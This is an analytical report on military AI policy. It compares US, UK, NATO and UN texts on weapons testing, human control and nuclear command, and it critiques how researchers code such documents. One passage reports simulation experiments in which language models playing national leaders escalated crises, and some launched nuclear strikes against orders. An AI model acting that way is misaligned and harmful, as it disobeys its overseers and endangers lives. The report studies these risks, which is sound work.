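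Even the effect of the 2023 directive is open to more than one reading. Michael Horowitz, the official in charge of the update, told reporters that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system" (Breaking Defense, 2023). On Tan's reading, the armed forces do not currently authorise the deployment of any offensive, fully autonomous weapon. Both can be true, since a department may allow a weapon's development without ever approving its use. Tan adds that no reports contradict this reading, but that the Pentagon has never directly said it has no such weapons in use.

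Tan wants clearer boundaries. The directive has a separate category of semi-autonomous weapons, for which an operator selects the individual target or a "specific target group", such as a particular formation of tanks. It does not say how tightly the operator has to define the group. Tan imagines a brigade that launches a swarm of drones at a formation that scouts detected 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones hunt down individual tanks in the area, it is unclear whether the operator still selected those targets. The swarm is semi-autonomous only if the operator did. If the machine selected them instead, it is hard to say what the commander who approved the original attack should answer for.

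In 2026, a Senate committee approved draft provisions in a bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, along with some of the directive's testing rules and a duty to report incidents with autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill does not specify what that judgment would look like. Putting the phrase in a statute would not make it clearer, but it would make it harder to remove, because a defence secretary can rewrite a directive, while changing a statute takes an act of Congress. A coding of the two texts should therefore give them the same score for content but different scores for authority.

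CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon directive's definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software as well. According to the paper, people still apply the term to the drone or missile that does the damage, while the decision about what to strike is moving into programs that combine sensor feeds and assign targets to many drones at once. The paper would count any software agent that meets the directive's test, whether it sits in a munition or directs a whole force. If the Pentagon adopted this definition, the directive's oversight would widen considerably, and the duty to allow human judgment would extend to targeting software with no change to the wording of that rule. The paper does not call for restraint, and it urges the United States to experiment with autonomy now, in training and exercises, because Russia is already learning from autonomous systems in Ukraine.

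## Safety testing in defence AI policies

A commander can exercise judgment over a weapon only if the weapon behaves roughly as expected, so most promises about human control depend on testing. But a ministry that promises "all AI systems will undergo rigorous testing" still decides what counts as rigorous, so nobody could later show that it had broken the promise.

### Six questions for a testing promise

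A reader can check a testing promise only if the text answers six questions: what the tests cover, what result counts as a pass, who runs the tests, which decision has to wait for the result, who can waive the requirement, and what happens when the software changes. This invented rule answers all of them:

"Before any unit receives the target-recognition software, the army's test centre will show that it mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones less than once in 1,000 images, taken in all weathers. Only the minister may waive this requirement, in writing. The centre will repeat the test for each new version."

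The word "rigorous" does not convey how much testing the pass mark requires. If the software errs once in 1,000 images on average, the chance of 3,000 images in a row without a mistake is 0.999 to the power of 3,000, or about 5 per cent. The test centre therefore needs roughly 3,000 images without an error to rule out a worse rate with 95 per cent confidence, and it needs them again for every version.

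Safety testing rules are weaker when they leave out important details. If a rule sets no pass mark, the testing centre can record poor results and still comply. If no decision has to wait for the results, troops may get the software before testing is finished. If the rule doesn't cover updates, a weapon that passed in March could be running different code in June. A company that tests its own system may lose a contract if it reports poor results. If officials can waive the rule without limit, they can bypass all its other requirements.

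### The Pentagon's directive on weapons

Section 3 of Directive 3000.09 contains the Department of Defense's testing rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. The rules apply no matter how the armed forces buy a weapon. Tests must be realistic and allow for an enemy who adapts. Testers must also look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning actions that nobody designed, and confirm that engineers can quickly reprogram the weapon with new data. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within the time and area its commander intended must break off or ask the operator for more input.

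The directive is vaguest about how well a weapon must perform to pass its tests. Tests must give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon works and seldom fails. The directive's glossary defines minimising failure as reducing unintended attacks to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". This is more sensible than requiring the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing, but the directive gives no figure and leaves officials to decide what is acceptable. The under secretary for research and engineering oversees work on minimum thresholds for risk and reliability, so figures may exist in unpublished Pentagon documents.

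The military service that owns the weapon runs the tests. The under secretary for research oversees testing during development, while the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation approves the plans for testing major weapons in realistic conditions. Three senior officials must confirm that test plans are in place before formal development begins. Before the weapon is fielded, two of those officials and one other must confirm that the tests assessed it under realistic conditions.

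Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from this senior review, and so are supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, provided they fire only at objects, not people. Exempt weapons must still go through the Section 3 tests, and officials must record why the review did not apply.

Human Rights Watch (2023) criticises a clause that lets the deputy secretary of defense waive the review "in cases of urgent military need", calling it a loophole. The criticism is fair, but the waiver does not cover the tests in Section 3. On paper, an urgently needed weapon could reach troops without the senior officials' approval, but it would still have to be tested. Coding the whole directive as "can be waived" would therefore understate its testing rule.

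In 2019, seven years after the first version of the directive, a Pentagon spokesperson told Breaking Defense that no weapon had been required to undergo the review. The outlet reasoned that either no proposed weapon had combined enough autonomy with the potential to kill, or officials had granted waivers. The statement is old and covers only the review, so it is not evidence that the services skipped tests.

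The directive has unusually detailed rules for testing updates. After a weapon's first operational tests, its owner must test any later changes to make sure they have not degraded critical safety features. Each new operating state, roughly a mode in which the weapon can run, must be tested separately. If a change alters how the weapon moves between modes, the whole system may need testing again. The director of operational testing decides how much of this testing is necessary.

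None of it applies to software outside weapons, such as a program that suggests targets to an officer. Buyers of such software follow general acquisition policy. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) sets out a way to check whether the Pentagon's software-buying rules support the test evidence that AI needs. It takes an imagined AI purchase and an ordinary software purchase through the same planning steps, and records where official guidance covers each required document. The comparison separates gaps specific to AI from those any software project would face.

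### Britain's principle and its later rules

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2022) came with a policy statement whose fifth principle requires AI systems to be "demonstrably reliable, robust and secure". Demonstrating reliability implies some kind of test, but the principle does not specify who runs it, what counts as a pass or what decision depends on the result. JSP 936, which the ministry published as *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), supplies most of these details. It uses "must" for compulsory requirements and "should" for recommended good practice, which makes its provisions easy to code.

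JSP 936 covers more than the Pentagon's directive because it includes decision-support tools and image recognition for surveillance as well as weapons. Developers must define the conditions in which a system is meant to work. Tests must cover those conditions up to their limits and show that the system behaves safely outside them. Teams must use separate datasets for training the model, for the developers' own tests, and for verification by another team.

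Each project must define its own performance targets and meet them with a level of confidence that matches the risk of failure. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, the project may argue that the risk is no greater than before. This flexibility is probably necessary for rules that cover both personnel software and weapons, but it gives outsiders no fixed figure for holding the ministry to account.

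The ethical risk of a project determines who approves it. Critical and severe risks go to the second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior officials, or in exceptional cases to ministers. Major risks are overseen centrally, for example by the ministry's committees on requirements and investment, and the rest stay with the part of the ministry that runs the project. The rating assumes that safeguards work, so if an untested safeguard fails, a dangerous system may already have been approved at too low a level. The method for rating risks is left to Part 2 of JSP 936, which is not public.

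When developers update a model, they must test its old abilities as well as its new ones, because retraining can make it lose earlier abilities. Staff must monitor systems in use and withdraw any that behave outside acceptable bounds. Every year, each main part of the ministry must send the second permanent under secretary a statement of assurance backed by auditable evidence.

A provision called tailoring weakens JSP 936. When an AI application cannot meet every requirement, the team assesses and manages the extra risk. The cover note also calls JSP 936 in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state". It tells teams that cannot yet comply to understand the risk and plan a route to compliance, so "must" is less binding than the preface suggests. The ministry also disclosed that AI helped to produce the cover page and foreword, and that people alone wrote the rest. The numbered paragraphs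 are therefore a safer source for studying officials' choice of words.

### Principles, a declaration and draft advice

The United States developed the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which appeared at a summit in The Hague in February 2023. The Lieber Institute's *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* (2023) reports 32 endorsing states as of 1 November 2023 and notes that the declaration is not legally binding. Vergun's *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries* (2023) reports 47 later that month. Under the declaration, states should ensure "appropriate and rigorous testing and assurance" of military AI within its defined uses and throughout its life. For systems that keep learning, they should check, for instance by monitoring, that critical safety features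 have not degraded.

Much of this wording is American. The Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles call for "explicit, well-defined uses" and for testing across "entire life cycles", and the phrase about degraded safety features also appears in Section 3 of Directive 3000.09. If a researcher found the same testing promise from 47 governments, they would all be endorsing one American text. Their endorsements would be good evidence that they accept the wording, but weak evidence that each ministry had thought about testing.

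In AGORA, an online collection of AI policies, the summary of the *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy* (2023) states that the declaration "mandates" rigorous testing. The testing clause itself uses "should". The endorsing states also say they will implement the measures, but the declaration has no legal force. A researcher who classified the declaration from the summary alone would wrongly record testing as a requirement rather than an aim.

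NATO adopted its principles of responsible use for AI in 2021. The reliability principle calls for testing a system within its defined uses throughout its life, and refers to NATO and national certification procedures. In November 2024 the UK Ministry of Defence reported that a NATO board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, which suggests that the allies did not yet have a common one.

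*Draft Guidelines for the Development of a National Strategy on AI* (2024), from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), recommends keeping test data separate from training data and limiting developers' access to it, so that they cannot tune a system to the test. It advises states that buy AI abroad to run their own acceptance tests, since foreign suppliers did not design the product for local conditions. It also suggests that governments publish reports on their testing, with sensitive details removed. The guidelines are not binding, and UNIDIR still presents them as a draft on its website.

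| Text | What the tests cover | Pass mark | Tester | Decision that waits | Waiver | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons in realistic conditions | "Sufficient confidence" | The service that owns the weapon, under Pentagon oversight | Development and fielding, if the weapon needs senior review | For the review, none for the tests | Retesting of changes |
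| UK principles issued with the 2022 strategy | AI systems across defence | "Demonstrably reliable, robust and secure" | Not named | Not named | Not covered | Duty to limit harm as systems change |
| UK JSP 936 (2024) | Most defence AI, inside and outside its intended conditions | Targets that each project sets according to risk | Developers, then a separate verification team | Approval at a level that depends on ethical risk | Tailoring after a risk assessment | Tests of old and new behaviour |
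| NATO principles (2021) | AI within defined uses | Not given | NATO or national certifiers | Not named | Not covered | Testing over the whole life, no procedure |
| Political Declaration (2023) | Military AI within defined uses | "Appropriate and rigorous" | Not named | Not named | Not covered | Checks such as monitoring |
| UNIDIR draft guidelines (2024) | AI in realistic conditions, including rare cases | Benchmarks that each state should write | For each state to decide | Deployment, and purchases from abroad | Not covered in the testing advice | Periodic reassessment |

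The Pentagon's directive and JSP 936 reach level 4 on the strength scale for safety testing, which means a rule with a responsible office and a check. NATO's principles and the declaration only state aims. The checks in both level 4 texts are internal. American officials file their reasons for skipping a senior review, and British boards send their yearly statements to a civil servant. An inspector with access could find out whether a ministry had followed these rules, but a foreign government or a journalist mostly could not.

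### The January 2026 memorandum

American policy built up its testing language over a decade. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) required rigorous verification and realistic testing, in nearly the same words as the 2023 version. In February 2020 the defence secretary adopted five ethical principles for AI, one of which, "Reliable", required testing throughout every AI system's life. In 2022 the department published a Responsible AI Strategy and Implementation Pathway to put the principles into practice. The 2023 directive required weapon developers to follow both the principles and the strategy, and required two Pentagon offices to turn them into "concrete, testable requirements".

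Hegseth's memorandum of 9 January 2026 mentions neither the principles nor the 2022 plan. He treats slowness as the main danger, writing that the Department of War must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of ...". AI researchers use "alignment" to mean making a system pursue the goals its developers intend, but elsewhere in the memorandum Hegseth uses "align" to refer to agreement between policies. The technical sense seems more likely here because the passage is about a race in military AI. Still, someone coding the document could not be certain whether he was accepting the risk that AI systems misbehave or that offices fail to coordinate.

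One section of the memorandum is headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'" and has the slogan "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism". It bans models with ideological "tuning" and calls for models without supplier restrictions that might limit lawful military use. Hegseth gave the Chief Digital and AI Office 90 days to set benchmarks for "model objectivity" as a main criterion for buying AI. This testing order is the easiest in the memorandum to check, because it names an office, sets a deadline and ties purchases to the results, but it concerns political slant rather than safety.

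The same section requires the under secretary for acquisition to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July 2026. The clause stops suppliers from forbidding uses that the law permits. Defense One took it to mean that AI need only meet the ordinary legal standard for using force, rather than a higher one for autonomy. That reading goes too far for weapons, because a contract with a supplier does not cancel the Pentagon's orders to its own staff. Defense One's warning that commanders might reinterpret or ignore the older policy is more convincing. The clause may also remove a safety check, since suppliers sometimes restrict a use because they doubt that their model is reliable enough.

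Hegseth also ordered a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" with authority to waive "non-statutory requirements", meaning rules that Congress has not written into law. Under Directive 3000.09, the deputy secretary can grant a waiver only if one of four senior officials requests it and the need is urgent. The memorandum attaches no such conditions to the board's power. The board could perhaps waive Section 3's tests, since they are required by a directive rather than a statute, but the directive itself has no waiver for tests and the memorandum leaves the question open. The board belongs to the under secretary for research, who also oversees the testing of autonomous weapons during development.

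The testing that the memorandum keeps is mostly learning through use. Units are to try out AI in the field, return feedback "within days not years" and receive fast updates. One project expands simulation. The Chief Digital and AI Office must report every month on how quickly the leading projects deploy AI and set measures of use and "mission impact", but Hegseth ordered no separate count of failures. The office must also arrange for the newest commercial models to reach users within 30 days of their public release, so a six-week test would be possible only if the supplier handed over the model early.

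### Which earlier documents remain in force

Hegseth told the Chief Digital and AI Office to make all existing AI guidance agree with his memorandum, but he did not cancel any earlier document by name. By contrast, when the Pentagon replaced the 2012 version of Directive 3000.09, it listed the old text under "Reissues and Cancels" on the first page of the new one.

| Document | Apparent status in late 2026 | Reason |
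|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2012) | Cancelled | The 2023 version replaced it |
| Ethical principles (2020) | In force for AI in weapons, less certain elsewhere | The 2023 directive reproduces them |
| Responsible AI plan (2022) | In force through the directive, but open to rewriting | Hegseth ordered officials to align existing guidance |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | In force, with a revision due since 3 September 2026 | The Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement |
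| AI strategy memorandum (January 2026) | In force | No later text is known to withdraw it |

An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's professional development site, also describes the 2023 directive as the rule that American forces operate under. The article is undated, so it is modest evidence.

The order to align guidance could change the testing rules without anyone amending the directive. Section 3 requires tests to show that AI in weapons is "robust", and the directive's glossary leaves the definition of robust AI to the 2022 plan. If officials rewrote the plan, the standard that a weapon has to meet would change. The Chief Digital and AI Office, which Hegseth expects to act as a "Wartime CDAO", also issues the guidance on how to test AI in weapons. Comparing editions of the directive would not reveal changes to the plan or the guidance.

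The Barrier Removal Board cannot waive statutory requirements, so it could not waive the testing provisions in the Senate committee's bill if Congress enacted them.

### How a count of "test" misleads

A search of the memorandum for the letters "test" finds six matches.

| Match | Number | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| "latest" | 3 | New AI models and innovations |
| "greatest" | 1 | New AI models |
| "test" | 1 | A project to "discover, test, and scale" new ways of fighting |
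| "test" | 1 | "Test and evaluation" in a sentence about "blockers" |

The word "test" appears twice in Hegseth's memorandum, and the first use concerns tactics. In the second, Hegseth writes that the department "must eliminate blockers to" a list of things that includes data sharing, security authorisations, "test and evaluation and certification", contracting and hiring. Read literally, this means removing obstacles to testing, as well as obstacles to data sharing. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", and the word "other" implies that testing is itself one of the obstacles. The second reading fits the rest of the memorandum better. On either reading, the passage doesn't promise any safety testing.

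Counting uses of the word "test" also understates some requirements. The sentence in Directive 3000.09 that requires new checks after a software change uses only the abbreviations "V&V" (verification and validation) and "T&E" (test and evaluation). The Pentagon's firmest rule on updates would therefore count as zero mentions, while the memorandum would have up to six.

Coding by meaning corrects most of this, but the memorandum would still score 0 for safety testing on the strength scale, the same as a white paper whose drafters never considered the subject. Texts that present testing as an obstacle need their own code, as threats of escalation do. That code has to depend on what the writer claims, not on which words appear together. The British cover note also mentions ethics alongside the word "barrier", but it denies that ethics is one.

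### Whether delay is itself a risk

The Pentagon argues that slow approval is dangerous because bases without working defences remain exposed while they wait. *Trump orders military to accelerate use of artificial intelligence* (Weaver, 2026) reports that in June the president ordered the armed forces and security agencies to adopt AI faster. In October Hegseth issued a directive to speed up work on defences against drones. A spokesperson for the responsible task force told Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, that it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat". By November Hegseth had issued a corrected version, according to *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026).

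British leaders make a similar argument. The UK government's open letter *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026) states that AI capabilities are doubling every four months. At that rate, a model that spends a year in testing would be one-eighth as capable as the newest one when troops receive it. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes a team with authority to move quickly, though the team's stated task is to deploy AI "rapidly and responsibly".

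Critics answer that untested AI is slower in the end. The UK Ministry of Defence argues in JSP 936 that assurance helps allies and commanders trust a tool, so they hesitate less and can move faster. It also warns of "technical debt", the faults that build up when developers hurry and that cost more to fix later. CSIS similarly finds that British procurement reforms have brought speed without necessarily dealing with the problems specific to AI. Senator Gallego also sent a warning against shorter testing when the Pentagon was due to revise its directive.

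An example with invented numbers shows how the disagreement can depend on how long testing takes. An army uses a model that misidentifies 8 per cent of vehicles. A new model misidentifies 3 per cent, but there is a 1 in 20 chance that it has a hidden fault, in which case it misidentifies 50 per cent. If the army fields the new model untested, the expected error rate is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 50 = 5.35 per cent, which is lower than the old model's. If the army tests first and keeps the old model whenever it finds the fault, the expected rate after testing is 0.95 × 3 + 0.05 × 8 = 3.25 per cent, but the rate stays at 8 per cent until the tests end. Over a year, testing first produces fewer errors if the tests take less than about five months.

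The Pentagon's reliance on quick feedback reduces the amount of testing that is worthwhile. If troops would notice the fault after a month and go back to the old model, the longest test that does more good than harm on average falls from five months to about two weeks. The memorandum's approach therefore suits software whose mistakes are easy to see and reverse, such as a tool that summarises reports, but it suits target recognition badly. In an average, a bus full of civilians counts as one misidentified vehicle among many. Soldiers may also never learn what was in the vehicle they destroyed, so the fault could go unnoticed for much longer than a month.

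## Escalation and nuclear decisions in official texts

Testing does not catch every fault, and in a crisis the reaction to a fault can do more harm than the fault itself. If a drone's software mistakes a coastguard vessel for a warship and the drone sinks it, the other side sees an attack and may retaliate. Officials write about this danger using terms such as escalation, miscalculation and threats to "strategic stability", a balance in which no nuclear power would gain by striking first. These terms cover at least four separate concerns, and a government that expresses one may not care about the others.

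### Four worries and the words for them

A coder needs a rule for each of four worries, because passages that express no concern use much of the same vocabulary. A machine may attack something that nobody meant to attack. Machines may act too quickly for people to correct them, even if every machine works as designed. AI may mislead or bypass the people who decide on nuclear weapons. States may rush systems into service because they fear that rivals will deploy theirs first. The example sentences below are invented.

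| Worry | Counts as concern | Does not count |
|---|---|---|
| Accidental engagement | "A malfunction could cause an attack that nobody ordered." | "Our systems will be reliable." |
| Decisions too fast to correct | "AI may leave commanders too little time to call off an action." | "AI will speed up our decisions." |
| AI in nuclear command and warning | "False data could push leaders towards a launch." | "We will modernise nuclear command." |
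| Arms race | "Competition in military AI endangers every state, including ours." | "We must win the AI race." |

Operational texts often address accidents. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires weapon developers to limit unintended attacks, which reflects concern about accidental engagement. It would reflect concern about escalation only if it also addressed how an enemy might respond.

Official texts present speed as a goal at least as readily as a danger. The Pentagon's 2022 strategy for Joint All-Domain Command and Control, a programme to connect sensors and commanders across the armed forces, relies on AI to process information and speed up commanders' decisions. According to Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, one of the strategy's five lines of effort is to bring nuclear command into the same programme. UN member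 states took the opposite view in *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a General Assembly resolution on AI in nuclear command. They warned of "shortened action and response windows" before a decision to launch. A search for "faster" or "time" would not distinguish the American strategy from the UN warning.

The word "race" is even less reliable as a sign of concern. China's 2024 call at the UN to prevent an arms race counts as concern, whatever China's motives. In a December 2021 position paper, its foreign ministry had urged states, especially major powers, not to seek absolute military advantage through AI, and had warned of miscalculation and escalating conflicts. But Klare (2025) points out in *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* that President Trump uses "race" for a contest the United States should win.

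Researchers have also raised the possibility that an AI adviser might itself favour escalation. Fujimoto and Benz describe experiments in which Rivera and colleagues had five language models play national leaders in simulated crises. All five escalated, sometimes suddenly, and most occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In later tests of 12 newer models, some launched nuclear strikes against orders, and better reasoning did not prevent it. Those models are now old, and a game has none of the checks of a real command post. The experiments are therefore evidence that the behaviour can occur, but not of how often it would. The General Assembly came closest to this worry when it mentioned "induced distortions in decision-making environments", but the phrase is too vague for a coder to tell what the drafters meant.

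### What nuclear powers have promised

In the summer of 2022 Britain, France and the United States promised to keep people in control of nuclear decisions, in a joint paper for that year's review of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this 1968 treaty, most members have renounced nuclear weapons and the five recognised nuclear powers have promised to pursue disarmament. The American *Nuclear Posture Review* of October 2022 said that a human would stay "in the loop" for actions critical to the president's decisions on nuclear use. In its AI strategy of the same year, Britain promised to keep its nuclear weapons under human political control at all times.

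The United States also included the joint pledge in the first version of its Political Declaration on military AI, in February 2023, but left it out of the version that other states endorsed that November. A study that coded only the final declaration would therefore miss the US commitment. All three governments still stood by the pledge in October 2025, after a change of US president, when France repeated it at the UN on their behalf. France's *Explanation of vote* (2025) commits them to "human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their decisions on using nuclear weapons.

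China joined the United States in a narrower statement on 16 November 2024, when Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) records that both leaders "affirmed the need" for people to keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, told reporters that the two countries had never said this before (White House, *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). A readout is one government's summary, not a signed text, but Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. The American readout is now on an archived copy of Biden's White House website, so a corpus drawn only from the current site would miss it.

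| Who and when | What people must control |
|---|---|
| Britain, France and the United States, 2022, repeated 2025 | Actions critical to informing and carrying out decisions on nuclear use |
| China and the United States, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| India, 2025 | The decision to use nuclear weapons |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Entire nuclear command, control and communications systems, with or without AI |

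A Soviet false alarm in September 1983 shows why the scope of these commitments matters. A satellite system reported incoming American missiles, but Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged the alarm false and told his superiors so. Had software passed the warning straight to the leadership, people would still have decided whether to fire, which would have satisfied the 2024 statement, but they would have had only minutes to decide, based on bad information. The British, French and American wording probably rules out such an arrangement, because a missile warning is plainly critical to informing the decision. However, it doesn't specify whether "involvement" means checking the sensor data or only forwarding the result.

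No leader has an obvious reason to hand the launch decision to a machine, so a promise to keep that decision in human hands may rule out little. Promises about warning and analysis would constrain a ministry more, since it has most to gain from AI there. None of the four statements names an office or a check, so none reaches level 4 on the strength scale.

Russia is missing from the table. It was also the only one of the five nuclear powers recognised by the NPT that the General Assembly did not cite when it took note of existing pledges in a 2025 resolution. The resolution cited China, France, Britain and the United States, and urged other states to make similar declarations. It understates the American position, because it attributes the broader pledge only to France and Britain and cites the United States only for the narrower pledge it shares with China.

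### The 2025 resolution and the votes on it

Mexico wrote the draft, and the Assembly adopted it on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. The resolution "demands" that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems for as long as the weapons exist. It urges nuclear-weapon states to publish policies and doctrines that put this into practice, and to report voluntarily to relevant forums on how they do so. The Assembly cannot bind its members on such matters, and Mexico stressed that the text would create no new process and cost nothing. A coder who scored only the verb "demands" would therefore overrate the resolution's force.

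No nuclear-weapon state voted for the resolution, not even China, whose own pledge it quotes (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026, *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus*). Many governments explained their votes in the First Committee, the Assembly's committee on disarmament and security. Automatic transcripts of the statements by Russia, India and several others are available in UN Transcripts' *First Committee, 21st plenary meeting* (2025) and *First Committee, 23rd plenary meeting* (2025). They are reliable enough to show what each state argued, but not its exact wording.

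| State | Position | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| United States, with Britain and France | United States against; the other two did not support it | Too little on the benefits of AI |
| Russia | Against | Nuclear powers should discuss this among themselves, and nobody has agreed what "AI" or "human control" means |
| India | Abstained | The concepts need more work, and AI might improve nuclear command |
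| Japan | Abstained | Risks and opportunities need balancing |
| Australia | For | The demand for human control is important, though the text needed more on opportunities |
| Switzerland | For | The concerns are legitimate, but the text neglects what human control means for nuclear weapons |
| Egypt | For | The aim is right, but negotiation weakened the text |

The complaint that the resolution neglects AI's benefits has some basis. The resolution mentions one use with approval, helping to verify disarmament, but omits others, such as spotting a false alarm sooner. However, this objection concerns the preamble, and the central demand is close to what Britain, France and the United States had already promised. The new element for them was the call to publish doctrine and report on it, which may have weighed more than the reason they gave.

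Russia's argument about definitions also has some force, given how long diplomats in Geneva have disputed what human control means for conventional weapons. It works less well against a narrow promise, since China and the United States agreed that people should decide on nuclear use without first agreeing on a definition of AI. Russia could have made the same statement while voting against the resolution, but did not do so in its explanation. Its appeal to "strategic stability" was about who should hold the discussion, so a coder should not record the phrase as concern that AI might make nuclear war more likely.

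Separate votes on individual paragraphs show that the resolution's paragraph on technical failings, such as malfunction, intrusion and bias, met resistance. *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025), kept by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, records that this paragraph received 104 votes in the Assembly, 14 fewer than the whole resolution. No state asked for a separate vote on the paragraph about shortened response times. Abstaining on the technical paragraph did not necessarily mean indifference. Switzerland abstained because it thought the wording confused ordinary digital risks with those specific to AI and implied that an AI error could directly cause a nuclear incident.

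The vote is a poor measure of how concerned states are about AI in nuclear command. Iran voted for the resolution and Britain did not, although Britain has published a pledge about its own weapons. Russia and the United States voted the same way, although only the United States has made any pledge. The 118 supporters were asking other countries to accept a rule, so their votes are good evidence of what they want from the nuclear powers but weak evidence of how they would run such systems themselves. Their concern seems to be growing. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* found more delegations than ever worried about AI in nuclear command in October 2025, and quoted Mozambique's warning that most safeguards "predate the age of algorithmic warfare".

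### What governments have since dropped

The NPT's members met in 2026 to review the treaty. InDepthNews (2026) reports that language on AI in nuclear command disappeared from the draft outcome during the talks, and that only Russia had opposed it in earlier drafts. This is a single press account, but it fits Russia's vote the previous autumn. The conference was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome (UN Press, *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks*). Arms Control Today's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) attributes the failure largely to a sentence about Iran's nuclear ambitions, so AI was not the main cause.

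The delegates did not adopt that last draft, which left out AI. If they had, the omission would have been as misleading as the gaps in the Geneva texts on autonomous weapons, because only one government had reportedly objected to the passage on AI.

The United States changed its position more openly on military AI in general. It voted for a UN resolution on the subject in 2024 but against its successor in 2025, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia. The General Assembly adopted the 2025 resolution by 167 votes to 5, according to UN Press. Klare reports that American diplomats said it risked leading to "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". They were objecting to international rules, not claiming that the risks are small. Taken with the pledge of October 2025, the vote suggests that the government accepts one specific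 limit on itself but resists discussing others in a forum where it can be outvoted.

Governments and campaign groups still met in Geneva from 15 to 17 June 2026 to discuss military AI. Klare's *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain* (2026) describes this as the first such meeting under UN auspices. The 2025 resolution also put nuclear command on the agenda of the General Assembly's next session, which opened in September 2026. *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* (2026), from the Indian think tank ORF, regards rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states as the main limits on progress there.

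### Escalation as something a rival does

Nuclear powers write most readily about escalation caused by other states. In the speech that repeated their pledge on human control, Britain, France and the United States criticised one nuclear power for an "opaque build-up" of its arsenal and another for "dangerous nuclear rhetoric" in a war of aggression. They named neither, but evidently meant China and Russia. They also rejected a claim in another draft resolution that promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons were "hastening nuclear decision-making", saying it did not reflect reality. They denied, too, that all nuclear powers' doctrines and modernisation programmes were adding to the danger.

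Three days later the United States told the committee that China was carrying out the largest nuclear build-up since the Cold War and that Russia was developing "destabilizing" weapons. North Korea had blamed its arsenal on American hostility. China, explaining a different vote, argued that the countries with the largest stockpiles, Russia and the United States, should cut theirs first.

Some of these accusations are true, but coders don't need to decide which. A ministry that accuses a rival of recklessness is not admitting that its own forces could start a conflict by accident. Counting such accusations as concern about escalation would make the most accusatory texts appear the most concerned. It could also reverse their meaning, since a ministry that sees the danger only in its rival may conclude that it should arm faster. Hegseth applies this reasoning to AI in his January 2026 memorandum,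 where he treats moving too slowly as the greater risk.

The coding sheet therefore needs a column for the source of the danger: the writer's own forces, a rival, all states, or the technology itself. The General Assembly's resolution would go under the technology, because it attributes the danger to "artificial intelligence-driven decision-making" and not to any particular country. China's 2021 paper would go under all states, though its stress on major powers is aimed mostly at Washington. The American speech would go under a rival. It also called for arms control talks, a separate aim, but left it to Beijing and Moscow to move first.

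### How a nuclear pledge became a ban on autonomous weapons

In April 2026, five student fellows at the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House published a preliminary report, commissioned by UNIDIR, on state attitudes to military AI. The report, *AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), says that Biden and Xi "came to an agreement on prohibiting AI control of autonomous weapons". The White House readout contains no such agreement. It has one sentence on human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons and another on developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner".

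The students' version changes the weapon from nuclear to autonomous and turns an affirmed need into a prohibition. On the strength scale, it would put China and the United States at 3 for human control of conventional weapons, a rule neither has accepted, and at 0 for nuclear decisions, the only subject on which they had agreed anything specific. The readout supports a 2 for nuclear decisions, because "affirmed the need" expresses an aim. The sentence on military AI is about developing the technology with care and does not mention human control, so it rates 0 for human control and at most 2 for general caution.

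A coder could have caught the error without knowing anything about the Lima meeting. The students gave no source for the sentence. Their nearest footnote, attached to a quotation from the Political Declaration, cites an NPR story published on the day Biden and Xi met, so they may have misplaced a reference. The claim also conflicts with Directive 3000.09, which does not prohibit any particular weapon. The phrase makes little sense either, because software already controls a weapon that selects its own targets.

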